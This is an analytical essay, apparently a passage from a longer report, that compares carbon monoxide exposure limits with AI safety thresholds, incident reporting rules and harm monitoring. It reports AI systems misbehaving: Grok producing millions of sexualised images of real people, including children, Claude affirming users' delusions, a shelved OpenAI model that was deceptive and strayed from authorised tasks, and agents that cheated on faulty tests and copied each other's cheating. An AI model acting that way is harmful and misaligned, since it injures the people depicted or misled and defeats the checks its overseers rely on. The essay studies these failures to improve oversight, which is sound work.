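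At the other extreme, a ceiling is appropriate when a moment at a high concentration can cause an injury that clean air afterwards can't undo. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*, from a US body that recommends workplace limits, explains that a shift average, alone or with a 15-minute limit, suits most substances. For some, such as irritant gases, only a 15-minute limit or a ceiling applies, because a brief peak can burn someone's airways even when the average is low.

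A lack of data can also justify a ceiling. Jayjock Associates (2015), a consultancy, suggests that if a chemical might cause severe immediate injury and no better data exist, its eight-hour limit should apply to exposures of every duration, however short. In the formula C × tⁿ = k, this means setting n to 0, so the permitted concentration doesn't rise as the exposure gets shorter. The consultancy acknowledges that this is overcautious whenever the true value of n is above 0.

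The case for NIOSH's ceiling of 229 mg/m³ has to rest on how quickly carbon monoxide can build up in the blood, because the gas doesn't injure people on contact. One minute at 1,000 mg/m³ adds only about 0.4 percentage points to a resting adult's COHb. But if the gas stays at that level, that adult's COHb passes 2% in about three minutes, and an active adult's does in less than two, long before a 15-minute average is complete.

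## What do today's AI thresholds measure, and is any of them a rate?

Most AI thresholds measure what a model can do in a test. At least one measures the share of dangerous questions that a model answers. A few are rates, but they measure how fast AI is improving. None of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI seems to limit harmful outputs per hour or per day, which is what a counterpart to WHO's carbon monoxide limits would have to do.

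A framework in this sense is a document in which an AI developer lists the model abilities that worry it and the precautions it will take once a model has them. Companies wrote the first ones voluntarily. Rules in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

### What the four companies measure

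Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has four thresholds. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

| Threshold | What the AI systems could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Filter dangerous requests, vet users who need exemptions, pay people who find ways round the filters, protect the model from theft |
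| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts needed to design a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 | Extend the same protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection |
| Sabotage by AI | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them |
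| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and check all critical AI development, fund ambitious security projects, get outside reviews |

The sabotage threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. An unchanged model can cross it if people come to rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems.

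Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop anything. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the right protections in place before reaching the next level. The current policy separates the company's own plans from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own. It does promise to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor and can't yet make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

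OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as the ability to amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical as the ability to create unprecedented new ones. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and those at Critical also need them during development.

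OpenAI doesn't wait for proof that a model has reached a capability level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert advice.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk if the company took no precautions. When a model nears one, DeepMind draws up measures to keep people from stealing or misusing the model. In April 2026, it also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, according to an update to an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the addition but objects that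 the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to anyone else.

Below each critical level, DeepMind has set an alert threshold. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached the level itself. How far below it the alert should be depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them:

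alert threshold = critical level − (improvement per month × months between tests)

If the critical level is a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, and the company tests every three months, the alert has to be at 65 or lower. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, an alert at 65 comes too late, and the company must either lower it to 50 or test more often. Real scores jump with each new model instead of rising steadily, but even a threshold on ability depends on an unstated assumption about how fast ability improves.

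Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level, according to its 2025 model card. DeepMind responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. This resembles the alert stage in a city's carbon monoxide plan, where the first measures are cheap and easy to reverse.

Anthropic used to require a full round of tests every three months, and Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, or a fourfold increase in effective computing power, because the shorter interval made its staff rush. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that nine covered how often to test.

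An interval of months between tests is reasonable for ability, since a finished model doesn't gain the ability to make weapons overnight. It is much too long for misuse, because the rate of harmful output can rise a hundredfold in an afternoon without any change to the model.

### One in twenty

xAI, which makes the Grok models, chose a different measure. xAI (2025) divided the risks into malicious use and loss of control, and set numerical criteria for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for help with things such as weapons. On MASK, a test of whether models say what they believe to be true, it had to be dishonest less than half the time. The later framework from xAI (2026), dated 30 June, sorts the behaviour it tests into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities that have both good and bad uses.

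xAI calls the 1-in-20 figure an "answer rate", but it is a share of queries. A model that answers 4% of restricted queries meets the criterion whether people send 1,000 of them in a day or 20,000 in an afternoon, although the number of harmful outputs rises from 40 to 800.

The share also doesn't show which questions the model answers. The model might always answer the same 5% of questions and refuse the rest. Or it might answer each question 5% of the time, at random, so someone who asks the same question 14 times has a better than even chance of getting an answer. Both behaviors produce the same test score, but the second is much less safe against a user who keeps asking.

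*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls these thresholds nearly meaningless because meeting them is little evidence of safety. It also criticizes xAI for releasing a coding model without saying whether it met the 1-in-20 criterion. The criticism of the number is largely right, but a published number at least lets outsiders see what a company has failed to report. Few of the thresholds on ability are precise enough to allow that check.

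### A speed limit on progress

Three of the four companies have also written thresholds about the pace of AI progress. In OpenAI's framework, one sign of Critical self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. DeepMind's September 2025 version had a level for AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic's threshold is the most detailed, and the company announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold.

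Anthropic defines a doubling as one year bringing as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. A doubled pace therefore means an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than 18-fold. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not just from more staff or computers, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

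The comparison uses an averaging window, although that term isn't in the policy. Anthropic's baseline is the fastest earlier progress that lasted at least three model generations, so one unusually good model can't raise it alone. But the policy doesn't specify how long the new pace has to last.

The length of the averaging window affects how quickly a change in pace shows up. If the pace doubled overnight and stayed doubled, a 12-month average would show only a 25% increase after three months and would take a full year to show the doubling. A three-month average would show it in three months, but one strong release could also look like a trend. The 12-month average understates a recent change much as an eight-hour average understates a short peak of carbon monoxide.

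Anthropic partly avoids the delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. US air officials can likewise declare an emergency when they expect a monitor to reach 40 ppm. In the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes Anthropic's 10 November filing to investors, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. Anthropic had conceded in an earlier filing that it sometimes noticed an acceleration only after it had happened.

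Outsiders had trouble checking whether the threshold had been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, the figures in Anthropic's private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, while most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been met by mid-July. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thought in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it had been met by November.

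METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to show whether the pace has more than doubled. Readers can't narrow the range much themselves, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers to go faster.

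Crossing the threshold requires outside review of any risk report on such models that Anthropic heavily redacts. The company told investors it was still evaluating the other implications. Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), its chief executive, proposed legal "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. The waits would total 12 weeks over the six further generations of models that Häggström assumes.

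These are rates, and the dispute over them shows how hard it is to measure a rate when the data arrive slowly and are private. But they don't measure harm or harmful output. A comparable carbon monoxide rule would limit how quickly manufacturers bring out bigger stoves, regardless of how much carbon monoxide reaches the air in anyone's kitchen.

### Four kinds of threshold

The thresholds fit into four kinds, though a few straddle two of them.

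| What the threshold measures | Examples | Nearest equivalent for a stove |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, or how fast it grows | Most thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The most gas the stove could give off |
| Share of queries | xAI's 1 in 20 restricted queries | Gas given off per kilogram of fuel |
| Events per unit of time | Apparently none in the four frameworks | Gas given off per hour |
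| Estimated probability and severity of harm | A proposal by Koessler and colleagues | Extra heart attacks among the people exposed |

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for the last of these in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. For instance, a company could decide that its model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. This is more principled than a threshold on ability because it directly limits what people want to avoid. An estimate of risk can account for who has access to a model and how closely the company monitors it.

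It would also let a company compare different dangers, which a list of alarming abilities doesn't. The company could ask, for example, whether a million dollars would prevent more deaths if spent on filters for biological questions or on protecting the model from theft.

The obvious objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities well. The worst events are rare or have never happened, attackers change their methods, and new models replace old ones within months. If a system runs for n years without an accident, that only shows with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one is below about 3/n, so demonstrating a chance below 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 accident-free years. Aviation can set a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because engineers can test parts separately and combine their failure rates. AI developers have no method as reliable,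 and the people making the estimate often work for the company that wants to release the model.

A threshold on ability still depends on a judgment about probability. Someone who decides that a model is too dangerous once it can help a science graduate make a weapon has made an unstated judgment about how many graduates would try and how many would succeed. Anthropic comes close to admitting this in its recommendations for the industry, where it asks developers to argue that people won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, which is a probability threshold without a number. That threshold also depends on what people could already do without the model, so the baseline can change as other models improve.

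Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on those thresholds. They want regulators to explore the subject too, since regulators have more right than companies to decide what risks the public should bear.

This seems sensible, and WHO set its three shorter limits in much the same way, but WHO had an equation that experiments on volunteers had confirmed. For AI, translating an acceptable risk into a test score still relies mostly on expert opinion.

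Risk thresholds also need a length of time. "A 1% chance of a major attack" could mean per day, per year or over the model's lifetime. A 1% chance every month is about 11% over a year. Aviation sets its limit per flight hour for this reason.

### From a test score to a potential rate

An evaluation result can be turned into a rate with one multiplication:

potential rate = success per attempt × attempts per hour × copies running

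This gives the number of harmful successes per hour if people used every copy for that purpose. It is the closest AI equivalent of a source's potential to emit.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a practice computer network in 2% of its attempts. Each attempt takes half an hour, so one copy makes two an hour, and an attacker runs 500 copies. The potential rate is 0.02 × 2 × 500, or 20 successful break-ins an hour. That would be 5 in 15 minutes, 160 in eight hours and 480 in a day. These figures are invented, but the rate always changes in proportion to each factor.

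| Change | Success per attempt | Attempts per hour | Copies | Potential rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 2 | 500 | 20 |
| More skilful model | 4% | 2 | 500 | 40 |
| Faster computers | 2% | 4 | 500 | 40 |
| More money for computing | 2% | 2 | 5,000 | 200 |

In this example, a test of success per attempt would detect only the more skilful model. A company could add safeguards in response to that doubling and miss the tenfold increase in the last row, which can happen without any improvement in the model.

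The success figure in the formula has to be for a single attempt, but testers often report how often a model succeeds at least once in several tries. If the 2% agent gets ten independent tries at a network, it succeeds at least once about 18% of the time. Putting 18% into the formula would give 180 break-ins an hour, about nine times the correct number.

The calculation also leaves out most of what happens outside the test:

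- Practice networks may be easier to break into than real ones, with no defenders who notice and respond.
- The attempts aren't independent. All 500 copies may depend on the same flaw, so one software update could bring the rate to zero. Equally, one copy may find a new flaw and pass it to the rest.
- The attacker can run out of worthwhile targets.
- Filters, limits on accounts and bans reduce the number of attempts that go ahead.
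- A successful break-in is not yet a harm, and some break-ins do thousands of times as much damage as others.

How much filters help depends on the kind of harm. If they stop 99% of attempts, the potential rate falls from 20 an hour to 0.2, or about five a day. That is a large improvement for ordinary break-ins. But if a single success would be a disaster, the chance of at least one within 24 hours is still about 99%, assuming independent attempts. A rate is therefore a useful measure for harms that add up, such as fraud. It is a poor measure for harms where one success is enough, and limiting ability is probably better there, which is why the companies' thresholds on weapons work that way.

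For harms that accumulate, companies could replace much of the guesswork with counts. Anthropic's 2024 plans describe one system that checks requests and answers in real time, another that examines conversations more slowly afterwards, and a procedure for responding quickly to new ways of getting around the model's refusals. The two systems could produce hourly and daily totals of detections, but the plans don't specify how many in an hour should trigger the procedure.

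### A reporting deadline is not an averaging window

The many time periods in AI laws are nearly all deadlines, which set how soon a company must report an event after learning of it. Unlike WHO's averaging windows, they don't determine whether there is an event to report. For AI output, a counting window would do that.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, has the most elaborate reporting deadlines. The first report is due sooner when the harm is more urgent.

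| Rule | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
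| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

One sufficiently serious event triggers each of these duties, so they work more like a ceiling than a window limit. Suppose a company's systems produce 80 harmful outputs in an hour instead of the usual four, and none of them leads to a death, a major breach or any other event in the table. Neither the 24-hour nor the 15-day reporting deadline starts. If one output contributes to a death three weeks later, the EU code's 10-day deadline starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, well after the burst has ended.

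SB 53 also makes it hard to add up harms across incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Six incidents that killed ten people apiece would each fall below the casualty threshold, even if they happened in the same week and had the same cause. In 2026, researchers began testing how well such reporting criteria fit real incidents.

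The law allows better measures. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and allows those thresholds to have several tiers. Under the EU code, developers define their tiers of risk mainly by what a model can do, but may add its tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. They must include at least one tier that the model hasn't yet reached. A company could therefore add a limit on harmful outputs per hour to its framework without waiting for a new law, though neither rule requires it to.

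According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The bill is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A limit on growth would raise the problem of peaks and averages again. If regulators allowed a gain of 12 points a year on some capability index, a company could make no progress for 11 months and then gain all 12 points with one new model, leaving everyone else very little time to prepare. A second limit on the gain in any one month would prevent this. Since capabilities arrive with each new model, the monthly limit would in practice restrict how much each model could improve on the last, and companies might respond by releasing models more often, with smaller gains in each.

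### A release that tests stopped

A threshold can have consequences without being a rate. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

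These tests measured how the model tended to behave, so the standard was probably closer to xAI's threshold, which is a share of queries, than to OpenAI's High and Critical levels. The standard worked because OpenAI still had complete control of the model. No customers were using it, so the rate of harmful output outside the company was zero, and OpenAI could keep it at zero by not releasing the model.

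That option ends on the day of release. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that passes every test can still produce a burst of harmful output months later, when someone finds a weakness that the testers missed.

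## What have bursts and slow accumulation of harmful AI output looked like?

The best-documented burst came from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which posted millions of sexualised images in the first days of 2026. The burst was easy to see because the images were public, yet the first restriction took eight days. The best data on slow accumulation are two companies' own counts of worrying conversations with ChatGPT and Claude.

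### Nine days of images

Grok has a public account on X, xAI's social network, where users could reply to a photo and ask Grok to alter it. Grok posted the result in the same thread. Interest rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk, who founded xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Many users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

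The Times journalists ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then extrapolated to all 4.6 million images from the period it studied. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 across the full set. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed a single 24-hour period.

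| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 161,000 | 6,700 |
| The Times | 9 days to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 11 days to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3.0 million | 11,400 |

The Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), shows that 6,700 an hour is an average over a whole day, although it is sometimes given as the peak of the burst. The averages over nine and eleven days are higher, so 6,700 an hour is unlikely to be even a typical rate for the burst.

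Oh's count probably included only some of the images. Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that share held on 5 January, 6,700 sexualised images an hour implies about 7,900 images of all kinds, but the Times total implies an average of about 20,000 an hour. No one seems to have published hour-by-hour counts, so the real peak is unknown, but if the CCDH's estimate is right, it must have been above 11,400.

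Estimates of the sexualised share range from 41% to 85%, partly because the definitions differ. For example, the CCDH included swimwear, and the Times counted only women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports a figure in between, with 53% of images showing people in minimal clothing. The choice of definition could double the total, but the number of images had risen 14-fold, so a monitor would almost certainly have detected the burst under any of these definitions.

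### What a limit would have caught

Even a crude count of all images would have been enough. Suppose X had set limits at three times the usual number of images over any running period of one hour or 24 hours. If posting had jumped to its average for those nine days, it would have exceeded the one-hour limit in about nine minutes and the 24-hour limit in under four hours. The real rise was surely more gradual, but it would probably have exceeded both limits within a day or two.

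The length of the window mattered much less than X's willingness to respond. The shorter window would have gained about three and a half hours, in which Grok posted roughly 29,000 sexualised images of women at the Times's average rate. It posted about 1.6 million in the eight days before X acted.

X had plenty of warning. On 5 January, a European Commission spokesman said publicly that Grok's sexual images with childlike content were illegal. The next day, X's head of product announced record engagement on the site without mentioning the images. Musk talked about punishing the users who made illegal content. One woman who reported altered photos of herself never got a reply.

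On 8 January, X limited image creation to people who pay for some premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X tightened the restrictions on 14 January, saying it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate Grok app and website still allowed sexual images.

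By then, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations, and some governments had threatened to suspend X. That pressure probably contributed to the second restriction. But investigations take months, and most of the images appeared in little over a week. Limiting the feature to paying users was easy and reversible, and X could have done it on 1 January if it had decided beforehand what would trigger the limit.

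### The leak after the burst

The restrictions ended the burst but did not stop the abuse. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had generated images in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images from 50,041. In 1,526 of those, or about 3%, Grok had complied with a user's request for intimate imagery of a real person. In all but 57, the user referred to the person pictured as someone other than themselves, which suggests that the person hadn't consented, though the researchers couldn't confirm this.

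These cases appeared throughout the 37 days, with no single spike. On most days the share was in the low single digits, and on the worst day it was slightly above 6%. A limit designed to catch a burst like January's would never have been triggered. The sample doesn't show how many such images Grok made in total, because the researchers saw only some of its conversations.

Of the 839 people who made these requests, 170 did so more than once and accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active accounted for a fifth. Counting cases by account would therefore have been useful even when the overall daily rate looked steady, because X could have stopped those nine people.

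The study also shows that the measured share depends on who or what does the counting. An open-source AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526. An automatic monitor using the same model would have reported a share of 5.3% instead of 3%. About three-quarters of the confirmed conversations combined two or more types of edit, such as a change of pose and a more transparent fabric. Each edit might look harmless by itself, so a monitor that checks one request at a time could miss what the user is doing over the whole conversation.

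### Slow harms in conversation

OpenAI published the most widely quoted figures on slow harm in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It gave shares of users and messages but no number of people, so the last column uses a figure of 800 million weekly users, as The Decoder did.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
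|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Neither the rows nor the weeks can be added together, because some people show more than one of these signs and the same person may appear in several weeks.

These are also counts of users in trouble, not of harmful outputs. Many of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice. Setting a limit requires knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly to them, but OpenAI gave only relative changes in that rate. It estimated that an update had cut poor responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%, but how many remained depends on how many there were before.

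*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, came closer to measuring what the AI system does. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, adopt values that aren't their own, or act against their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

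About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. In some of these, Claude told users repeatedly, over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, that they were right about elaborate plots against them. The severe form was rarer for value judgements, at about 1 in 2,100, and for actions, at about 1 in 6,000.

The researchers also looked for evidence of harm afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have taken on false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted in ways they regretted, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had written. These are probably underestimates, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't return to the chatbot to say so.

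A one-hour limit would help little here because, if the share is steady, busy hours differ little from each other and the harm builds up within long conversations and across many of them. A longer window might show more. In conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. Anthropic can't explain the rise, which may reflect a change in Claude's behaviour, in who gives feedback, or in what they choose to rate.

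Complaints would not reveal the problem either, because users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, but people who had adopted false beliefs kept rating their conversations favourably. As with carbon monoxide, the people exposed can't be relied on to notice. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

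### Would incident rules notice?

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested how well reporting criteria detect cases like these. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and rules in fields such as public health and finance.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? |
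| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal the model, or did its developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other incidents in a set period? If so, assess them together |
| 5. Severity | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
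| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that could affect other systems or countries? |

Each incident ends up in one of three categories. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. The researchers then worked through ten incidents, varying the details to see what would change the result.

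| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Claude for espionage | Escalate | Met the test for immediate escalation |
| Grok's sexualised images | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | A warning sign without severe harm |
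| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI didn't cause the attack |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

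The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events with a clear cause. They were harder to apply to the Grok images and the psychological harm, because each image or conversation fell below the severity threshold. Both cases therefore depended on the fourth criterion, which groups related incidents within a set period and is the closest thing in the framework to an averaging window.

Even then, the result depended on judgment, and another team could reasonably have reached a different one. Gomez and colleagues rate the Grok images as severe or worse in aggregate, but neither case reached the severe level in any one category under the scale's numerical definitions. Both scored just below it in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine category scores. The sample was also small, and the researchers chose the incidents and designed the criteria themselves.

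They identify four design patterns that make existing rules miss incidents. One is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer can see that its model has helped someone with a weapon, but it usually can't see what that person does next. WHO's rules on infectious disease avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

Rules also tend to assess each incident separately, as California's SB 53 does. The EU, however, requires banks and other financial firms to add together computer failures with the same root cause. A similar rule for AI would have treated the Grok images as one very large incident instead of millions of small ones.

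Other thresholds are hard to measure or leave out serious cases. One of the EU's tests is whether a developer has infringed fundamental rights, which the developer can't easily tell from its data. SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage are clear, but a breach that distressed 10,000 people could fall below both. The financial rules use several moderate thresholds instead, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

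The fourth pattern matters most for slow accumulation. Reporting rules are written for incidents that start and end, but psychological harm from chatbots has no start or end. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition. If its presence alone triggers a response, the trigger is always active, but without that trigger nobody has to respond.

### Looking for abnormal change

Gomez and colleagues propose acting when a harm shows an "abnormal change in its rate, severity, or distribution". For example, a company that usually detects 100 harmful outputs a day might find 300. It might still find 100, but with far more of them serious. Or the number and severity might stay the same, but most of the victims are now children.

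They call this tolerance-based monitoring. Payment companies already work this way with fraud. They expect some losses every month, and escalate when losses rise beyond a set tolerance. For AI, the proposal has three steps:

- Agree on categories of harm. OpenAI's signs of psychosis and Anthropic's disempowerment potential overlap, but no one can add them up or compare them.
- Measure continuously. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a snapshot, which can't show a sudden change.
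- Set tolerances, such as a spike above the baseline, a sustained rise over a set period, or a fixed threshold for one kind of harm.

The order matters because companies that start with the last step will each choose their own baseline. Good baselines will take time, precise figures and probably data from several companies. Gomez and colleagues, for example, describe OpenAI's 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts and attribute a count of about 500,000 people to OpenAI, but OpenAI reported suicidal signs separately and gave no count.

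This approach would have caught Grok's January burst easily, but a baseline can also make a steady harm look normal. After a few weeks at 3%, Grok's intimate images would have become the baseline, and only a further rise would have counted as abnormal. A slow increase could also go unnoticed if the company updates its baseline every month. A harm growing by 3% a month would not look unusual in any single month, but its rate would be 43% higher after a year. The fixed thresholds in the third step are therefore essential. WHO's 24-hour limit for carbon monoxide, for example, stays the same however long a stove has been leaking.

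### Cheating that spreads

A burst is more likely if one harmful act raises the chance of another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with 20,111 AI agents across 17 experiments. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests was wrong. Its instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it. Vaid counted it as cheating when an agent's code broke this rule to pass the faulty test.

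When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's code, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and left them in the record, 34% of the agents who saw them cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents Vaid hadn't planted that cheated rose from 11% (about 21 of 191) in the first round after the cheat to 30% (about 57) three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

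A warning worked much better before the record showed a cheat as accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't mark a cheat as accepted or rejected, compared with 82% when the record showed the cheat as accepted. This is the best experimental evidence here for reacting early, since a step that works after one cheat may do little once the system has approved the cheat.

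Vaid's experiments don't show that every AI system will produce bursts. They used only programming problems, and most ran on a single OpenAI model. In most of them, Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, the cheating disappeared when the agents moved on to a second problem.

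Still, the results cast doubt on any limit that assumes independent events. If 191 agents each had an independent 2% chance of cheating, about four would cheat in a typical round, and 57 would be practically impossible. If agents copy one another, a single cheater can lead to 57. Grok's burst may have grown in a similar way, because every request and image was public and people could copy one another.

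### The tip that took 81 days

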